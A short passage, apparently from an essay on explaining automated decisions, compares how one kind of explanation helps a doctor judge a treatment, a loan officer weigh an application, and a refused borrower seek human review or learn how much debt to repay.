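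This approach can help a doctor judge whether a treatment will improve the real outcome, because it directs the doctor to the medical evidence. It leaves the other four questions open. A loan officer could use the same kind of argument before deciding on an application, and a refused borrower could use one to ask a human reviewer to reconsider. But a borrower who wants to know how much debt to pay off before reapplying needs the lender to calculate the amount.
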